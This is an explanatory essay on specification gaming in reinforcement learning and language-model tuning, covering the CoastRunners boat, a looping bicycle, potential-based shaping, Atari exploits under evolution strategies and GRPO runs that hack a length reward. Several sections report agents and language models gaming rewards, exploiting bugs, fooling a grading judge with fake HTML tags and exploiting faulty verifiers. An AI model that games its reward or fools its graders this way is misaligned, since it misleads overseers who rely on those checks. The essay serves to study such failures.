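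Researchers still can't rely on tests to identify correct patches. *SWE-Gate* (2026) argues that passing functional tests is not enough for software-engineering agents, and *Decided or Open* (2026) considers how to compare repair tools when nobody knows which patches are correct. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found that two language models still produced overfitted patches for bugs from real Python projects. Letting a model use test results to refine its patch resolved some additional bugs but also increased overfitting.

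## The racing boat that circles for points, and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

A repair tool gets its score after the patched program has run, but a reinforcement-learning agent can earn many small rewards during a single attempt, so it may be able to collect the same one repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent it trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

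The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, so it would have ranked above them as a racer on a benchmark that recorded only points. OpenAI doesn't say how many training runs ended in the lagoon, and it reports no second run with a better-designed reward.

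### From random steering to the lagoon

OpenAI doesn't trace the training either, but ordinary updates could plausibly produce this behaviour. At first the agent steers more or less at random. When it happens to hit a target, the points arrive soon after the steering that earned them, so the update makes that steering more likely. Reaching the finish takes a long run of good moves, which random steering almost never produces. In the lagoon, a boat that happens to keep turning comes back to the same targets and scores again, so the updates reinforce the turn and then its timing. As the policy settles into circling, the agent explores less of the course.

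This might suggest that the agent got stuck on a second-best solution, but circling can be the best policy for the reward as written. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a circling boat earns 10 points every 20 steps forever, while a boat that finishes earns 100 points after 300 steps and nothing else. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 10\,\gamma^{20k} = \frac{10\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \approx 45,$$

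and finishing is worth $100\,\gamma^{300} \approx 5$. The finish would have to pay more than 900 points to match the lagoon.

Discounting widens the gap here but doesn't create it. If we cut the race off after 1,000 steps and add up the points, circling earns 500 and finishing still earns 100. An evolutionary algorithm that ranked boats by total points would therefore also favour circling if any of its variants found the lagoon, and a better learning algorithm would only have learned to circle sooner.

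### Bonuses that cancel

Krakovna and colleagues blame the boat's behaviour on poor reward shaping. Shaping means adding intermediate rewards, such as the Lego arm's reward for grasping. These extra rewards can change which policy is best, but in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind that always leaves the best policy unchanged.

To build one, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the distance the boat has covered along the course. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

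$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Discounting aside, the agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses that reward when it moves back. The theorem is that adding this bonus to a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, adds that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to do so if the environment could work in any way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem and identifies all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

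We can see why it holds by adding up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. As $T$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did. Adding the same number to every policy's score can't change which policy scores highest. If an attempt can end early, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, or the agent could gain by choosing where to stop.

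Without discounting, the bonuses on a lap that returns to its starting state add up to exactly zero, just as a walker who returns to the foot of a hill has descended as far as she climbed. With discounting, the sum for a single lap can differ slightly from zero, but the total over the whole attempt is still the same for every route.

In the invented race, we could replace the target points with a bonus of this kind, using a potential that depends on progress along the course and is zero at the start and after the finish. Circling forever would then be worth nothing, and finishing would still be worth about 5.

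But this works only because the invented race has a reward for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues call the target points a shaping reward, whereas in OpenAI's account they were the game's score. A potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are best under the underlying reward. If there is no underlying reward, all policies are equally good, including circling. So OpenAI would also have had to reward finishing.

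OpenAI proposed getting the goal from people instead. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to complete the course, or learn from human judgements of its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer what a racing game usually rewards. These methods replace one specification with another, which can also be flawed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on human judgements, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

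### The bicycle that rode in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into a similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), 18 years before the boat. They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

Balancing needed only a simple reward. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent's only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. The agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning, how the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

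Penalising falls doesn't guide the bicycle to a particular place, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal. They didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in a loop.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal, and that each lap takes it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres away again. It loses no points for moving away, so it earns 40 points per lap for as long as it stays upright. Now suppose the bonus is the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 40 points on the way in and loses 40 on the way out, so the lap earns nothing. The bonus here was an aid to a separate task, so the theorem applies more directly than it does to the boat.

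Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several of these algorithms, an agent that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The bonus therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess. More experience would not have corrected the circling bicycle, because its loop did earn the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had written.

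### A wrong measurement without a loop

CoastRunners counted hits on targets correctly, but OpenAI was wrong about what the hits would mean. The Lego arm that flipped its brick had a different problem. Its program measured from the wrong point on the brick and recorded a grasp that had not happened, so the arm could earn reward without going round in a loop.

The theorem covers this case as well, because $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, including a badly measured one. If Popov and colleagues had given the faulty grasping reward as a potential-based bonus, it could not have made flipping a better policy than stacking. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given agent will find the best policy. The grasping reward was meant to lead the agent to stacking, and a bonus for flipping would still have led it toward flipping instead.

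Another of their failures shows the same gap. An arm that had picked up the brick wouldn't stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The arm could collect these rewards at every step of a 150-step attempt. At the published values, holding the brick throughout earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 points, while completing the stack by step 50 earns about 100. Holding on was therefore not the best policy, but letting go meant an immediate loss. An agent that has rarely or never stacked a brick has little evidence that a larger reward will follow.

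Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards that had caused the trouble. They started each attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task, sometimes with the brick nearly in place, so the arm could reach the stacking reward by chance. With that reward alone, all of their agents learned the full task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. However, the method required a trained controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

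### Do more capable agents game more?

Krakovna and colleagues expected better algorithms to find flaws that poorer ones miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested a version of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed stand-in rewards, each paired with a "true" reward, for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on the stand-in rewards, scored them on the true ones, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

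The true reward fell for five of the nine stand-ins as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the agent was rewarded for high average speed, but the true reward depended on keeping the average commute short. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway kept moving, so average speed rose, but the wait on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

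Pan and colleagues also varied other things that might make an agent more capable, testing each in a single simulation:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, more training on a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- **Precision of actions.** When cars could control their acceleration more finely, the stand-in reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
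- **Quality of information.** With more random testing for infection, the epidemic agent did about as well on the stand-in and slightly worse on the true reward.

Pan and colleagues built the flaws in deliberately, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often ordinary reward functions are exploited. Two of the five cases also look more like disagreements about priorities than like a boat going in circles. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward because it also counted the political damage from acting before the danger was visible. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive.

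In another Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without flying anywhere.

In most cases the stand-in rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. A designer could therefore check that the two usually rise together and still get an agent that exploits the cases where they differ. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Different detectors worked on different tasks, but each performed close to chance on at least one.

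The later comparison of language models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues points in the same direction, though less sharply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds a mathematical account of how stronger optimization can magnify an error. It considers language models tuned on human preferences, and writes the learned reward for an answer as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

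where $q$ is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, $s$ is a feature that people happened to reward but that doesn't make answers acceptable, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the part that matters. Tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. Answer A is acceptable 60% of the time and answer B 40%, but only B has the irrelevant feature, so $s$ is 1 for B and 0 for A. If $\alpha = 0.5$, A's reward is 0.3 and B's is 0.7. Before tuning, half of the model's answers are acceptable. Tuning with $\lambda = 1$ lowers that share to 48%, and tuning with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to about 40%, because the model then almost always gives answer B. If A had the irrelevant feature instead, the same tuning would raise the share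 towards 60%.

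## One Atari game under several optimizers

The boat, the bicycle and the simulated creatures differed in task as well as optimizer, so comparing them can't isolate the optimizer's effect. Atari games allow a closer comparison, because researchers have trained many kinds of agent on the same games with the game's own score as the specification. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) ran two evolution strategies on eight of these games. In Q*bert, an evolved player scored nearly a million points by triggering a bug.

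Both algorithms trained the same neural network, which had about 1.7 million parameters and chose joystick moves from the last few screens. In each generation, they scored 798 noisy copies of the network on one game each. Canonical ES, a basic method from the 1970s, kept the best 50 copies and moved the network to a weighted average of them. The other algorithm, from OpenAI, used all the copies and weighted them by rank. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) had used it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Each algorithm got three training runs per game, equivalent to five hours on 800 processors, and each finished network then played 30 games.

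### Two strange ways to play Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping on every cube in a pyramid to change its colour while avoiding enemies. Canonical ES found two strategies that were not aimed at completing levels.

In one, the agent collected some points and then started baiting an enemy. It waited until the enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could do this again. The agent was using the game's rules, much like the agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners.

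In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score shot up, when the game should have moved on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they call it a bug in the game. Correcting the program would stop this exploit, but the baiting would still work until someone changed the points or the extra lives.

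The table gives the average Q*bert score of each finished network, and its spread over the 30 games.

| Algorithm | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| OpenAI's ES | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The average of 263,242 is misleading because the winning network triggered the bug only sometimes, and it scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 5,000 would give almost exactly the average and spread in the table. The network's parameters were the same in every game and only the opening conditions varied, so even a network that has "found" an exploit may trigger it in only a modest share of games.

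Without the bug, evolution's results were unremarkable. The other five runs scored in about the same range on Q*bert as two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN and A3C, for which Salimans and colleagues list published scores of 4,590 and 13,752. Across all eight games, canonical ES did significantly better than OpenAI's version in 9 of 24 paired runs and significantly worse in 7.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no reinforcement-learning agents themselves, so their results don't show that evolution finds the Q*bert bug and reinforcement learning doesn't. They also point out that reinforcement-learning agents sometimes train on clipped rewards, which limit the reward from any single event. Such agents have a different specification from the evolved players, which were trained on the full score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the full score drew the evolved players towards large rewards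 at the expense of the main objective. In Space Invaders, for example, the best agent hit every one of the mother-ships that occasionally cross the top of the screen.

### An evolution strategy that follows a gradient

The two families also overlap more than their names suggest. OpenAI's ES is close to a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the expected reward.

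Let $\theta_t$ be the current parameters and $F(\theta)$ the score of a network with parameters $\theta$. The algorithm draws copies from a normal distribution $p$ centred on $\theta_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. It needs to know how the average score would change if it moved the centre. Only $p$ depends on the centre, and the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_t}\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta)\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\log p(\theta)\big].$$

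For a normal distribution, $\nabla_{\theta_t}\log p(\theta) = (\theta-\theta_t)/\sigma^2$. If copy $i$ has parameters $\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is its random noise, then averaging over $\lambda$ copies gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_t}\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda}F(\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The algorithm multiplies each random change by the score it led to and averages the results. Suppose a network has one parameter and $\sigma = 1$. If raising the parameter by 1 scores 12 and lowering it by 1 scores 8, the estimate is $(12-8)/2 = 2$, so the parameter should go up.

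REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, relies on the same identity but puts the randomness in the actions. If $R(a)$ is the total reward after a sequence of actions $a$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a;\theta)\big].$$

The match isn't exact, because OpenAI's ES replaces the raw scores with ranks. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance of the REINFORCE estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in a game, while the variance of the ES estimate doesn't depend on game length. That favours ES in long games where actions have lasting effects. Joel Lehman and others objected in 2017 that ES does more than approximate a gradient. It optimizes the average score of many slightly different networks, so it favours solutions that still score well after small changes to the parameters.

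Still, if OpenAI's ES and REINFORCE both exploited the same flaw, that would be weaker evidence that specification gaming is one phenomenon than if two unrelated methods did. This matters more now that researchers also use evolution strategies to tune language models.

Canonical ES is a little further from a gradient method. It discards 748 of its 798 copies and, by its published formula, gives the best one about 8% of the total weight. A single copy that happens to trigger a bug can therefore change the network considerably, whereas OpenAI's ranking gives the top copy barely more weight than the next. This might be why canonical ES found the Q*bert bug, though it might also have been luck.

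### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the optimizers found the same *good* strategy. So when two optimizers find the same exploit, that doesn't by itself show that optimizers are especially likely to converge on exploits.

The player in Breakout bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best agents trained by reinforcement learning open a hole at one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it bounces around and clears many bricks. The best canonical ES player did this too. The tunnel is clever play rather than an exploit, since the point of the game is to break bricks. When both methods find the same solution, it may only mean that the solution scores well and both searches can reach it. The same is true when they find the same exploit.

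The evolved player was also much less reliable. The three canonical ES runs averaged 106, 80 and 13 points, and the best network quickly lost some of its games. A3C's published score is 552. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained Breakout players five times with OpenAI's ES and got different behaviour. Their players moved the paddle to one spot and mostly left it there, which is a mediocre strategy in Breakout. In another game, Centipede, staying in one place beat every strategy their reinforcement-learning agents found.

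### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether one optimizer games more than another, researchers need to hold several things fixed:

- **The task and the specification**, including any clipping of rewards.
- **The network**, since a larger or differently built one can represent different behaviour.
- **The budget.** This is ambiguous, because equal computing isn't equal experience. Salimans and colleagues gave ES a billion frames of each game, against 320 million for A3C, and estimated that the two needed about the same amount of neural-network computation.
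- **The tuning.** Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six sizes of parent group for canonical ES before settling on 50.
- **The number of runs**, which should be the same for each optimizer and much larger than three.

Three runs can show that an exploit is possible, but they provide almost no information about how often it happens. An exploit that occurs in 20% of runs has about an even chance of appearing in none of the three. The Q*bert bug appeared in one of the six runs in the table, and if the two algorithms were equally likely to find it, there was a 50% chance that this run would be a canonical ES run. Even if all three canonical ES runs had found the bug and none of the others had, chance alone would distribute three finds that way one time in 20.

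### Odd gaits and robots that stand still

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used many more runs. Their method tries a random change to a controller's parameters in both directions, then moves them in the direction that scores better. They describe ES as a more complicated version of the same algorithm. Their controllers set each motor using a weighted sum of sensor readings, with no neural network.

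Mania and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid from 100 random seeds. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards, and some moved in a swirling motion. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, calls these gaits "rather peculiar". Salimans and colleagues had seen evolution strategies produce humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, but never saw this with TRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used for comparison. However, Mania and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning produced a variety of gaits, so odd walking isn't unique to searches over parameters.

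I would hesitate to call any of this gaming.

 

The reward was for moving forward without falling, and these humanoids did move forward. The survival bonus is a clearer case of specification gaming. The benchmark gave the humanoid 5 points for every step it stayed up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000 points. One earlier study had measured progress by the time taken to reach 2,500 points. With the bonus, random search found controllers that made the robots stand still for all 1,000 steps, so Mania and colleagues removed it during training.

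In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) then gave both families a bonus of this kind. They trained five simulated robots with OpenAI's ES and with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 50 million steps and ten runs each. The reward combined speed towards a target with a bonus for staying upright and small penalties.

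ES earned more reward on four of the five robots, but the PPO robots were much better at walking to the target. In most runs on those four robots, ES found a posture that let the robot stay still and collect the bonus. The fifth, a humanoid, shuffled on the spot to delay falling. The same flawed measure therefore led to gaming under ES and mostly to walking under PPO, as we would expect if specification gaming is several phenomena.

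Pagliuca and colleagues suspect that the noise explains it. PPO explores by adding randomness to the robot's actions, which makes it hard to hold a pose. ES changes the parameters between attempts and barely disturbs the actions, so a robot can stand still. Noise can't be the full explanation, though, because Milano and Nolfi later tested TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a deterministic policy, and the bonus helped it learn to walk.

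Someone who thinks specification gaming is one phenomenon could also reply that PPO hadn't optimized hard enough. It earned less reward than ES on those four robots, so it had missed a strategy that earns more. PPO and ES may also have used different networks, since PPO ran with its software's default settings, and in the later study its networks were larger than those for ES.

Removing the bonus reversed the result for two of the robots in that later study. They learned to walk with ES but fell over after a few steps with PPO. Pagliuca and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison should tune the reward for each algorithm, and *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) skips a comparison with PPO for this reason. Separate tuning makes sense for finding out which algorithm walks best, but in a test of which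 one games more, it would repair the flaw being tested.

Designing a better reward for ES also took some work. When Pagliuca and colleagues simplified the reward, the humanoid learned to push its joints past their limits and then reverse its motors, adding their force to the simulator's correction. This launched it towards the target in an unrealistic jump, and then it fell over. The researchers had to add a penalty for pushing the joints too far.

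### An equal budget for finding loopholes

A more recent comparison, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), simulates 32 real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies and earned reward for their simulated outcomes, such as a cheaper flight, without being told to look for loopholes. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it.

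Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, more than any of the three methods that left the model's parameters unchanged and had the same number of attempts. Taking one large batch of samples found 54%, an evolutionary search in which the model recombined and mutated text found 53%, and repeated prompting found 43%.

That lead didn't carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search each found about 52% of the loopholes planted in 20 invented regulations. When Liu and colleagues moved those regulations into fictional worlds, reinforcement learning still found 52%, but evolutionary search found 59% and the single batch 61%. Another language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases from the real regulations.

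The single batch did well for a method with no feedback. The real loopholes were already public, so the model used in all four methods may have learned many of them from its training text.

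## One language model tuned by evolution and by reinforcement learning

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026, first released in September 2025) tuned the same language model on the same flawed reward, using ES in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. Some of the reinforcement-learning runs learned to answer questions with short strings of nonsense symbols, and none of the ES runs did. This is closer to a matched experiment than the Atari comparison, which took its reinforcement-learning scores from other work, or the robot studies, which may have used different networks for each method.

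### A reward that counts characters

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that already followed instructions. Qiu and colleagues wanted it to answer more concisely. They wrote a short reference answer $s$ to each question and scored the model's answer $y$ by

$$R = -\,|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)|,$$

where len counts characters. Training used only two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". (That is true of penguins but doesn't follow from the premises, which makes no difference to a reward that only counts characters.)

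The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so the correct short answer "8" and the meaningless "#" both earn the maximum. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling earned more points than finishing. The experiment can therefore show which of two equally rewarded solutions an optimizer tends to reach, but not whether ES would avoid a wrong solution that the reward favoured.

### GRPO and the drift penalty

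The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and during GRPO training it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 30 in this experiment, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The standard version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

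Suppose that 29 answers to "3 + 5 =" are 300 characters long and the last is "#". The long answers score −299 and "#" scores 0. After the comparison, "#" has an advantage of about +5.4 and each long answer has about −0.19, so one lucky sample dominates the update. An "8" in place of the "#" would have had the same effect.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

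$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_0$ the original. If the tuned model always gives an answer that the original gave half the time, the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the original gave that answer once in 10,000 times, it is 9.2. The penalty is this divergence times a weight $\beta$, so it makes nonsense expensive, because the original model rarely produced any. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO with $\beta = 0$ and with ten values from 0.01 to 1. They gave ES no penalty at all.

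ES used 30 noisy copies of the model at each step, so both methods generated the same number of answers per question. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and Qiu and colleagues repeated each setting four times with different random seeds. They tested the tuned models on eight other easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 answers to each.

### What the runs produced

The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85. Rewards are rescaled so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off.

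| Method | Setting | Reward | Drift (KL) | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | $\beta$ = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | $\beta$ = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | $\beta$ = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES | Noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
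| ES | Noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

ES earned about as much reward as GRPO, usually with less drift, and its results varied much less from run to run. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times higher, but that figure matches GRPO's largest standard deviation divided by ES's smallest.

Qiu and colleagues left the models that hacked the reward out of the averages. This makes the first two rows hard to interpret, and may partly explain why GRPO appears to drift less without a penalty than with one. It also means that when they say ES matched the reward of weakly penalised GRPO without hacking, they are comparing ES only with the GRPO runs that didn't hack.

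A model that answered every question with "#" would score almost 1, because the reference answers are only a few characters long. The best ES average, 0.919, corresponds to answers about 160 characters too long or too short. Most ES answers were close to the right length, so a minority of long ones probably pulled the average down. Therefore, someone who thinks specification gaming is one phenomenon could reply, as with the PPO robots, that ES had not finished optimizing.

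Qiu and colleagues don't say how many runs produced nonsense. They report an average with a spread for each of the two affected settings, which requires at least two unhacked runs out of four, so probably two to four of the eight GRPO runs were hacked. None of the eight ES runs in the table were. If the methods were equally prone to hacking, two hacked runs would both be GRPO runs 23% of the time, and four would all be GRPO runs 4% of the time. The difference could be real, but the sample is small.

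### Noise on every token

Qiu and colleagues propose two causes. The simpler one is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives the model many chances to produce, by luck, a single token that exploits the reward. Suppose the original model answers with a stray symbol once in 10,000 tries. If every step covers both questions, training samples 60,000 answers, so the symbol would appear about six times even if its probability never rose. Each time, it would produce a large update like the one for "#".

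ES adds noise to the parameters before the model starts generating text. In this experiment, each noisy copy then always chose its most likely token, so a stray symbol could appear only if the noise had made it the most likely token. ES therefore differed from reinforcement learning in how tokens were chosen as well as in where the noise was added. Running ES with random token choice would help separate the effects of these two differences.

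The explanation applies only to exploits that are rare at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which 56.2% of the answers the verifier accepted from the starting model were wrong. Training raised that share to 97.8%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. The exploit would also have been available to ES from the beginning, so the position of the noise would have given little protection.

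### Exploits that fill too little space

The other proposed cause is that ES optimizes the average score of many noisy copies of the model, as it did in the Atari experiments, and a narrow exploit raises the score of only a few copies.

In a hypothetical model with one parameter, an exploit scores 1, but only when the parameter is within 0.1 standard deviations of the exploit's best setting. An honest solution scores 0.6 within 2 standard deviations of its own best setting, and all other settings score 0. The standard deviation here is that of the noise ES adds to the parameter. Averaged over that noise around each best setting, the exploit scores about 0.08 and the honest solution about 0.57, so ES favors the honest solution although its peak is lower.

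The size of the ES update supports the same conclusion. If one copy in 30 finds the exploit and the other 29 all get the same low score, the successful copy gets a normalised score of +5.4, the same as the "#" in the GRPO example. But with the settings Qiu and colleagues used, the update moves the model only about 9% of the way towards that copy. If the exploit is narrow, the next 30 copies will probably miss it.

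Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether exploits in reinforcement learning really are narrow. The gradient measures how quickly the expected reward $J$ changes as the parameters change, and it tends to be large around a sharp peak. They therefore trained models to maximise

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

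where $\gamma$ sets how strongly training avoids steep regions.

In one experiment, small Qwen models were trained on school maths problems. A second language model, the judge, could see the right answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the smaller Qwen model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The model's gradient grew as this began, and its true accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose. The table gives final accuracy on test problems, averaged over three seeds for the smaller model.

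| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In a separate summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues added random noise to a model's parameters 32 times and recorded the largest drop in reward. After an initial spike, this measure of sharpness fell along with the gradient and the reward model's errors. The noise resembles what ES adds at every step, so the result fairly directly supports the idea that rewards are more accurate at flatter solutions.

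Ackermann and colleagues didn't train anything with ES, so their work doesn't show that flatness explains the ES result. Their theorem also assumes continuous actions, while text consists of separate tokens. The nonsense symbols may not be a narrow exploit either, since a model that has become almost certain to answer "#" would probably keep doing so after a small change to its parameters. A direct test would add ES-sized noise to the hacked GRPO models and count how many still produced nonsense.

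Ackermann and colleagues warn that a preference for flat solutions could encourage hacking if the reward has a maximum that is flat but wrong. They haven't seen this in their experiments, but the ES robots that stood still to collect a survival bonus look like an example, since many small changes to a controller would leave a motionless robot standing. Qiu and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call ES "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking", because the flatness argument gives a reason to expect protection only against narrow exploits.

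### Less drift in the answers, more in the parameters

Qiu and colleagues suggest that models tuned with ES are also less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the idea that ES leaves the rest of a model unchanged. They used Qiu and colleagues' ES code to tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Throughout training, they also tested the model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning that was not part of the reward.

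The ES model had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps. Its HellaSwag score kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best, while the GRPO model's stayed stable. After 500 steps, the ES model's parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far from their original values as the GRPO model's, in Euclidean distance. ES changed most of the parameters, while GRPO left about 95% of them practically unchanged.

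This is compatible with the low drift in the conciseness experiment because the two studies measured different things. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers, on eight short questions. Abdi and colleagues measured how far the parameters moved. Parameters can move a long way without affecting answers to a few easy questions, and the movement may still damage abilities that those questions don't use.

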